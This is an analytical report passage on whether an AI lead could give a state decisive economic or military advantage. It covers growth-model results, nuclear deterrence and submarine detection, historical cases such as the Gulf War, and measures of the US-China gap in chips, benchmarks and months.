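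In runs where technology improved itself (a positive λx), even strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap only 12% of the time. Acting earlier raised that to about 25%. In runs where the gap grew through use and investment alone, strong denial worked 93% of the time, although only about 80 runs fell into this group. Containment did much worse in both groups. When technology improved itself, the median run took about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap and the fastest took three, compared with a median of about 14.5 years otherwise.

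*Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. The results support this best when λx is positive. In other cases, strength mattered at least as much as timing. At the same fivefold gap, weak denial succeeded 30% of the time and strong denial 93%, and starting strong denial somewhat later made it only slightly less effective.

Denial is also hard to put into practice, because it works by restricting the leader's chips and supply chains, which a country with a fifth of the leader's income seldom controls. The country already ahead is usually the one best placed to use such a policy.

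### If AI can't replace everyone

The model's strongest assumption is that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so an economy with more AI can grow without running short of workers. Sytsma works out the equations for a weaker version of this assumption, without reporting new simulation results, and concludes that a decisive advantage is still possible.

How much weaker it gets depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can stand in for people. In the weaker version, a country's effective labour per person is

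(1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

and A is the amount of work its AI does relative to its people. Suppose that the follower's AI does as much work as its people do, so A = 1. The table shows how much more effective labour the leader has if its AI does 10 or 1,000 times as much work as the follower's.

| AI work, leader relative to follower | Perfect substitutes | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
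| 10 times | 5.5 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 500 times | 270 times | 2 times |

When σ is 2, people are still useful, but the leader can mostly do without them, and a large enough AI workforce still wins. When σ is 0.5, the leader's effective labour can never exceed twice the follower's, because some work still needs people, who become the bottleneck. The formula for σ = 0.5 is the same as the bottleneck formula for a job that is half AI and half human. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that the drag from human labour fades as AI use grows, but this holds only when σ is above 1.

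Evidence from programming suggests that σ isn't fixed by the technology. In the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers were the bottleneck, but became less of one once managers accepted reviews by AI. An economy could make the same change in one job after another, though it would do so more slowly where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a person to sign.

In RAND's model, a leader could still become dominant with a low σ, because the model assumes that better technology makes both people and AI more productive. The leader could keep extending its lead if its AI kept inventing better tools and methods for its human workers, but if its AI only supplied more AI workers, the shortage of people would limit its progress.

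## Military advantage in history and in strategic argument

The economies in RAND's model take years to diverge. Wars can be much shorter, so a lead too small or too brief to bring economic dominance might still be enough to win one. Strategists disagree about whether AI could give its owner a decisive weapon in a single step.

### The case for a decisive step

Nuclear powers deter each other because each expects the other to strike back after a surprise attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s a large AI lead could remove the fear of retaliation. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once, keep the rival from firing on warning, and shoot down any missiles that survived. A state known to have this ability could threaten to win almost any war.

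Pimpale's central claim is that cost, more than physics, has prevented this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI did most of the design, engineering and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, a tenth as much as each missile the rival added. Huge fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors would become affordable too.

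The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites support only part of this. Research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of their spending. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require AI to remove at least two-thirds of production costs, which include welding, assembly and purchased parts. Pimpale points out that research and testing also account for much of the price of parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

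Satellites and interceptors also take years to build, and the rival can see them being built. A hacking attack on the networks that carry launch orders could come without warning. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said this might be the most plausible way to stop a rival from retaliating. The jump in AI hacking skill in 2026 has made such an attack easier to imagine. But the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real networks, and if the first attempt failed, the rival could retaliate against the attacker's cities.

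### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a state may need a wide lead in AI to dominate a rival. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper imagines AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who want to race assume that some level lets a state dominate every rival below it, even one just a level behind. But a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

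The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, doubt that AI advances will turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and AI can't yet speed up their production much because robotics has progressed slowly.

Rivals can also keep the gap narrow by stealing models. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level withstands the best-funded state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A state that steals a finished model removes much of the leader's advantage, provided it has the chips and skill to use the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say none of this is conclusive, since companies may improve their security and self-improving AI could open a wide gap quickly.

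Their picture of levels describes general ability better than particular skills. The 2026 hacking tests showed that a model not far behind overall can fail completely at a task its rivals often manage. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether one such skill could decide a conflict with an opponent that still has its army and nuclear weapons.

### Numbers against quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off in a battle of attrition. Suppose that one side has A units, each destroying a enemy units per hour, and the other has B units, each destroying b. The losses are then

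dB/dt = −a·A and dA/dt = −b·B

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a·A² − b·B² stays constant during the battle. The side with the larger value of quality times the square of its numbers therefore wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army whose weapons are half as good needs only √2, or about 1.4, times the numbers to be equally strong.

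*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues at RAND, 2026) applies Lanchester's square law to aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts the example of Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, an advantage that three times as many P-51s could offset. By the same arithmetic, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 jets that are each nine times as good, and about 300 drones would survive. The RAND team suspects that nine to one is about the largest quality advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

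The square root weakens the advantage of a side that relies on better AI. In the earlier calculations, a threefold compute lead lengthened the tasks a model could complete by between 19% and 70%. If the lead improved weapons by the same proportion, the follower could offset the improvement with 9% to 30% more weapons.

But AI can also help a leader field a larger force. The RAND team estimates that a robotic fighter would cost less than a quarter as much as a crewed Chinese J-20. AI could also help a commander decide where to fight. If two equal forces of 100 units meet, they destroy each other. But if one catches the other in two separate halves, it beats the first 50 with 87 units left and the second 50 with 71 left, even though it started with no more units and no better weapons.

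The square law holds only if every unit can find and fire at any enemy unit. When units can only fight one at a time, as in a narrow pass, quality counts as much as numbers. And if a new capability reduces the other side's quality to zero, for example by jamming all its drones, no number of drones will help. The law is a good argument against expecting a modest improvement in weapons to win a war, but it doesn't rule out a capability that stops the enemy's weapons from working.

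### Finding every submarine

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. Winter-Levy notes that one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one boat has probably not achieved a meaningful victory. If a rival has ten boats at sea and the attacker finds each one independently with probability p, the chance of finding them all is p^10.

| Chance of finding each boat | Chance of finding all ten | Boats missed on average |
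|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

Improving detection from 50% to 90% would be a major engineering achievement, but the attacker would still probably miss at least one boat. With a further, seemingly smaller improvement to 99%, the attacker would probably find them all. Steady progress in detection could therefore change the strategic balance quite suddenly.

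The independence assumption is doubtful, because the searches share sensors, software and sea water. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most areas, which helps every boat there at once. A new detection method could instead expose every boat at once. Suppose it has an even chance of working, and finds each boat 99% of the time if it works and 1% of the time if it doesn't. The average chance of finding each boat is still 50%, but the chance of finding all ten is now 45%, not 0.1%. By following boats in peacetime, the attacker might also learn whether the method works.

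Shared conditions help the defender too, since one good countermeasure can protect a whole fleet. Winter-Levy suggests jamming, false sensor data and decoys that play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. If these cut the chance of finding each boat from 99% to 90%, the attacker's chance of finding all ten boats drops from 90% to 35%. Burdette's team expects AI to improve deception by timing movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage and by directing swarms of decoys.

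The attacker must also sink each boat it finds. If it has a 99% chance of finding each boat and a 95% chance of sinking a boat it has found, its chance of sinking all ten is 54%. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that an attacker who knows only roughly where a boat is must spend many warheads on that stretch of ocean, and China has only about 600.

Specialists disagree about how close anyone is to the top of this curve. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that might expose submarines and concluded that only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. One reason, according to a seminar summary from MIT, is that satellites and laser sensors would need advances far beyond what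 now seems plausible, which bears directly on Pimpale's plan. Stefanick (2025) likewise expects a hunt for American missile submarines to be enormously expensive and its result highly uncertain. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, are much more pessimistic, warning that countering detection "may be insuperable".

Sanchez has the stronger case on existing methods, because sea water blocks radar almost completely and modern submarines are quieter than the ocean around them. But Sanchez judged the AI methods from unclassified research, where a secret breakthrough would not appear. A forecast covering decades is also bold now that AI has begun to speed up research.

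### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This was the kind of lead that believers in a decisive step describe, in which one side has a weapon its main rival lacks. During those years, the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

Winter-Levy attributes the restraint to politics. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The arsenal was also small at first, so even a ruthless government could not have been sure of a quick victory.

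The use of the atomic bomb against Japan is evidence that a lead in military technology can bring a large strategic advantage. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The United States was already at war and willing to use the bomb, and Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. These conditions help explain why the bomb helped to end that war but gave the United States little control over the Cold War that followed.

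An AI monopoly would probably be shorter than the nuclear one. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb. Enriched uranium is scarce, and governments can block its sale. AI methods spread through published papers and downloadable models, and chips are sold around the world. Dotterrer estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by about three months, slightly less than AISI's estimate for hacking. A lead that short would give a government little time to build anything with it, although the advantage from a secret discovery, such as a weakness in a cipher, could last longer.

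### What decided the Gulf War

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops. This loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, and the best published forecast of coalition losses had been three times too high. Many people credited advanced technology and expected later wars to go the same way.

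Biddle thinks they misread the war. US Marines in tanks from the 1960s suffered losses as light as those of Army units with the newest ones. At the Army's training centre in California, crews playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-designed T-72 tanks almost always beat American units equipped with the M1A1, the tank that did so well in Iraq. Technology alone therefore can't explain the result. Biddle argues that better technology let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before.

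The Iraqis made many mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away across the flat desert and barely slowed an American shell. Forward observers also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming, so many crews were out of their vehicles when it came.

Biddle tested the explanation with a computer model of one battle, 73 Easting, in which American armoured cavalry wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. Analysts reran the simulated battle with different mistakes and equipment. In the real battle, the attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

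| Iraqi mistakes | American force | US vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | As in 1991 | 2 |
| Poor positions only | As in 1991 | About 2 |
| No warning only | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Neither | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
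| Poor positions and no warning | As in 1991, but in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting only one mistake would have gained the Iraqis almost nothing, but if they had corrected both, the Americans would have lost more than 70% of their vehicles, even with their technology. Soldiers using thermal sights, for instance, can see through a sandstorm but can't see a tank hidden below ground level. A technical lead that was overwhelming against a careless defender would have been close to useless against a careful one, and the attacker had no control over which it would meet.

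Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued that the coalition had so many advantages that either its technology or its skill alone would have been enough. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered that Press was explaining why the coalition won easily, when the puzzle was why it lost so few people. Press had cited a battle in which supposedly capable Iraqis still failed against the M1A1. Biddle pointed out that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there scored no more than 11 hits at point-blank range, though they knocked out four M1A1s. Biddle's reply is convincing on casualties, but a strategist who only wants to know who will win may find Press's question more useful, and a simulation of one desert battle can't settle it.

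If Biddle is right, an AI lead is worth much more against a badly trained army than against one of equal skill. AI might also narrow the gap in skill, because even a mediocre model could remind a commander to post observers and agree on a warning signal. A country behind in AI would be unlikely to need the best chips for that.

### How fast armed forces adopt AI

A better model has no effect on a battlefield until an army uses it. The American targeting system Maven shows how quickly a model can have an effect when the work is mostly data processing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official who said that image recognition raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

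American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Choosing targets was probably no longer the slowest step. Steckler adds that the United States struggled to achieve favourable strategic results from the bombing, so even a fiftyfold gain in one part of the work did not decide the war.

Cheap AI has had a clearer effect on Ukraine's drones. According to a report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. An army without it would have to launch about five times as many drones to reach the same number of targets. The square law doesn't lower that multiple, because each drone flies only once. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance for $300 a drone, so this large gain takes very little compute.

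More compute in a data centre may not help a drone much, because the drone's model has to run on a small chip with a small battery. The best object-recognition models that fit on such hardware do about 30% worse than laboratory versions, according to Steckler, and every drone in Ukraine still needs a human pilot.

Organisations often change more slowly than technology. The US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. Steckler lists eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including habit, procurement rules, factory capacity and the need for testing. A war with an equal opponent would lower most of these barriers, but by then it could be too late to redesign units and find suppliers outside China for drone parts. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise identifies integration as the key to China's goals for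 military AI.

If the leader gets a new capability four months before its rival but takes a year to put it into service, while the rival takes six months, the rival's forces will have it two months earlier. Dotterrer therefore treats speed of adoption as what decides who is ahead, and the Pentagon now wants its forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of release. That target is realistic for software on an office network but much less so for a ship or an aircraft. Hacking tools need no new factories and little new training, so a short lead could matter first in hacking.

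### Waiting or acting early

Nobody knows which level of AI, if any, would be decisive. This uncertainty can itself be dangerous, because it changes what a rival stands to lose by waiting.

Suppose that a rival would lose 100 units of whatever it values if the leader crossed a decisive threshold. It can prevent this by sabotaging the leader's AI projects, at a cost of 30. If it knows that the threshold is ten years away, it should wait, since a treaty or a countermeasure might make sabotage unnecessary. Now suppose the rival thinks that the threshold could equally well come in any of the next ten years. Waiting one year carries a 10% risk of losing 100, an expected loss of 10. If q is the chance that a treaty or countermeasure removes the danger during that year, the expected cost of waiting and then acting if necessary is

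10 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 30

This is less than 30 only if q is above about 26%. A rival that thinks diplomacy or its own engineers are less likely than that to succeed would do better to act now, even though the leader may be nine years from the threshold. If nothing happens in the first year, the risk rises to 11% in the second, so the pressure to act grows.

A rival's response also depends on whether it can see the danger coming. Thousands of new satellites would be obvious and leave time to respond, but Winter-Levy warns that a leap in analyzing intelligence already collected could be invisible. A rival that expects no warning may act on suspicion, or put its missiles on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more likely. The newsletter Import AI similarly concludes from a RAND study that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

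*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this incentive into a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival's project to build superintelligence, so that no power would start one. The threatened attacks would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattack, with bombing data centres as a last resort.

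Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in buying time this way but doubt that the arrangement would last. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without large, conspicuous data centres. If developers learned to stop sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles would still threaten them, and one side might fire at the wrong building. The arrangement also works only if every government already believes in it.

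Another critique, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and recommends that the United States prepare for whatever course AI takes instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the example above, defences that halved the rival's loss from 100 to 50 would lower the required q from 26% to about 7%. The rival could then reasonably wait even if it thought a treaty unlikely, and the leader would have less reason to fear an attack on its data centres.

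## The American lead over China in chips, scores and months

A government deciding whether to wait or act against a rival needs to know how far apart the two sides are. The size of the American lead over China depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Estimates range from threefold to 25-fold in chips, from 3% to 15% in benchmark scores, and from a couple of weeks to nine months in time.

### Counting chips

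*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. More than half of China's total were Nvidia chips weakened to comply with American export controls, and the rest came from Huawei.

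Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's top speed relative to Nvidia's H100. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5. If every American chip were a B200 and every Chinese chip a 910C, the threefold lead in numbers would be a tenfold lead in compute. Both countries also use older and weaker chips, and Epoch AI's figures for compute delivered since 2022 give a ratio of about seven. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says "roughly 10 times" in its text, but its chart gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio of about six.

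According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, speed is also an imperfect measure. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

The gap between the largest sites is wider. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings can use, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as many. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, about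 an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

The gap is largest in current chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. That comparison leaves out other chipmakers in both countries and the Nvidia chips that reach China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a similar figure, 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, and projects a fall to 2% in 2027.

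The American lead is much smaller when measured by data centres' electricity use. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts 2024 consumption at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States and 140 in China, counting all data centres and not just those for AI. China has enough power to run more advanced chips but is short of the chips themselves.

### Scores and index points

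Published gaps in benchmark scores are far smaller, and they vary by source. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's early in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures don't form a trend, since Stanford's early figure was already lower than Bloomberg's record low.

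The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on which tests are averaged. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Chinese model trailed by an average of two percentage points on three mathematics tests, and by an average of 35 points on tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting software in another programming language. On one of the mathematics tests, which has 30 questions, GPT-5.5 got everything right and DeepSeek scored 97%, which amounts to about one mistake.

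CAISI also combined its results into an index, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. Where DeepSeek's model solves half the tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 93%, and where it solves a tenth, GPT-5.5 should solve 61%.

At the end of 2025, the top Chinese model on Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, and the top American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so this gap equals about seven and a half months of progress. But Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153, a width of nearly a year's progress.

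The gaps in points and in months can also be inconsistent. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months to gain. The two figures probably differ because the frontier rises in jumps. Suppose a follower matches a model that the leader released four months ago and has not yet improved on. If the leader now releases a model 8 points better, the gap goes from 0 to 8 points overnight, but the follower is still at a level the leader reached four months ago.

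### The lag in months

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average predates the strongest Chinese models of 2026, whose lag varies widely from test to test.

| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | American model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | 8 months |
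| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Average progress through "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.6 | 5 months |

The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ mainly because the tests differ. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than the developer's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some tests private, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers to those. CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts China's access to chips, but choosing the tests in advance makes deliberate bias harder.

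The figures for GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, which suggests that a follower doesn't always lag most in the most dangerous skills.

Estimates of the American lead differed most over Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the lead, after it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the lag at a couple of weeks. But on the simulated company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's result was close to that of Opus 4.6, released in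 February, which had averaged 16.

Even Moonshot AI's own results for Kimi K3 were mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. By late November opinion had shifted again, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that China's lag could grow to nine months.

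### Why a large gap in chips can produce a small gap in models

A country with few chips can still concentrate them on one training run, and Horinger alone is large enough for a big one. Its chips can perform 1.6 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second at most. If a training run used 30% of that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (0.3 × 1.6 × 10^20) ≈ 2.1 million seconds

or about 24 days. One Chinese site could therefore carry out a run as large as any that stayed under the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Colossus 2 would need less than two days at the same efficiency, but both countries would end up with a model.

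This calculation favors Huawei. The site probably serves many customers, and RAND considers China to have no match for Nvidia's software and networking, which make thousands of chips work together. A failed run would also use up a much larger share of a Chinese developer's capacity.

CSIS expects that concentrating chips will eventually stop working for China. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and CSIS cites estimates that a frontier model could need millions by 2030, more than China could assemble from smuggled, weakened and domestic chips. That forecast assumes training runs keep growing. If developers can stay at the frontier with runs of 10^26 FLOP, China's difficulty will be finding enough chips for everything besides those runs.

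Efficient methods also reduce the number of chips a run needs. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, while the American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, about 120 times as much. Grok 4 scored 2.4 points higher on the index, equal to about two months of progress, though it came out four months earlier. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if that figure is ten times too high, Grok 4 used about 12 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking.

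Chinese developers invented some of these methods. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, credits them with cutting the computation needed for attention about tenfold. In its basic form, attention compares every token with every other one, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes 10 billion comparisons. If a model first selects the 10,000 most relevant tokens and compares each token only with those, it makes 1 billion comparisons, plus the computation needed to select them. Burke thinks the shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to find such methods while American developers simply used more compute.

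Once someone publishes a method, developers in both countries can use it, which helps explain why the gap stays small. It is a weaker explanation of who is ahead, because American developers can adopt Chinese methods and run them on more chips. Anthropic argues that China's innovations have not made up for its shortage of chips.

### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's finished model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The follower pays for the questions and a much smaller training run, while the leader has already paid for the experiments and training behind the answers. The follower's own compute therefore understates the compute its model depends on.

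In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and four other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. The agencies also said distillation had let DeepSeek understate the cost of training a model, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

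According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. This is plausible, because American companies block many requests for working attacks, so anyone copying their public models would collect few examples of hacking. But Moonshot AI might have worked harder on coding than on hacking, which would produce the same results.

Distillation helps a follower most when the leader sells access to its best model. A follower can't start distilling a model while the leader keeps it to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and is unlikely to overtake the leader by imitation alone. A follower that relied on distillation would tend to stay a few months behind, which is roughly where most estimates put China.

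Anthropic says that Chinese developers stay close through talent, distillation and loopholes in export controls, and that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies because they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

A rough test of that claim is under way. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that in November Washington and American developers moved to stop Chinese developers from using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in nearby countries, and training on American models' outputs (distillation). If the Chinese lag grows during 2027, these three practices must have mattered. Because the restrictions came at the same time, the lag alone won't show how much distillation contributed.

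### Where the shortage should still show

China's chip shortage should show most clearly in how much AI it can run. Counts of users or tokens processed are hard to compare between countries, so estimates of the deployment gap mostly start from chips. RAND treats AI systems as virtual employees and concludes that ten times the compute lets the United States employ about ten times as many.

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a sevenfold American lead in compute is nearly 30-fold per person. That figure overstates the difference in what people can use, because American companies serve customers all over the world. The success of Chinese open-weight models also depends less on the supply of Chinese chips, since an American firm can run Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia hardware.

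Cheaper models could narrow the gap in deployment. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how firms use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. CAISI made a more careful comparison, using an American model of similar ability, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A saving of that size can't make up for a sevenfold shortage of chips, and prices may not reflect how much compute a model uses.

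The United States also leads in investment. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Colossus 2 should also allow more experiments than Horinger. On the earlier assumptions, Horinger could complete about 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year and Colossus 2 more than 200, or smaller experiments in the same ratio. In the research model that Tadepalli borrowed, seven times the research compute with the same staff makes software progress about 2.4 times as fast. The American advantage is probably smaller than that, because several American companies split the chips and repeat some of each other's experiments, and Chinese developers can read whatever those companies publish.

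RAND expects the shortage to limit how many Chinese companies can work at the frontier and how many models each can train at once. A comparison between the best American model and the best Chinese one would not show either limit.

### The case for compute as the unit

CSIS argues that compute should be the main unit for measuring competition between the two countries. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so governments can estimate how many exist and restrict who buys them. Large data centres are visible from space. Estimates of compute can also help predict future capacity, because chips ordered this year determine how much AI a country can run in the next few years, whereas a benchmark score measures an existing model.

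Lawmakers have used compute for similar reasons. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26. A developer can multiply the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run to work out before training whether a rule will apply, whereas test results are available only after training.

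Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend these limits in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. They consider training compute a rough guide to what a model can do, and would use it to choose which models to examine more closely rather than to determine which are dangerous.

### Where compute misleads

Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 5 × 10^24 three years later, below both limits. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and Kimi K2 Thinking about an eightieth as much. Grok 3 would therefore be over both limits and Kimi K2 Thinking under both, although Kimi K2 Thinking scored six points higher.

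Comparisons between countries have the same problem. A chip count leaves out the quality of a developer's methods and anything its models learned from a rival's models. Effective compute is supposed to include methods, but outsiders would have to estimate the methods' efficiency from the models' performance, so they could not count it beforehand as they can with chips.

Compute is also harder to count and control than its supporters suggest. RAND describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export rules. That silicon gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. CSIS warns that China could hide large clusters inside industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use looks normal, and that the United States might discover major Chinese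 advances one or two years late.

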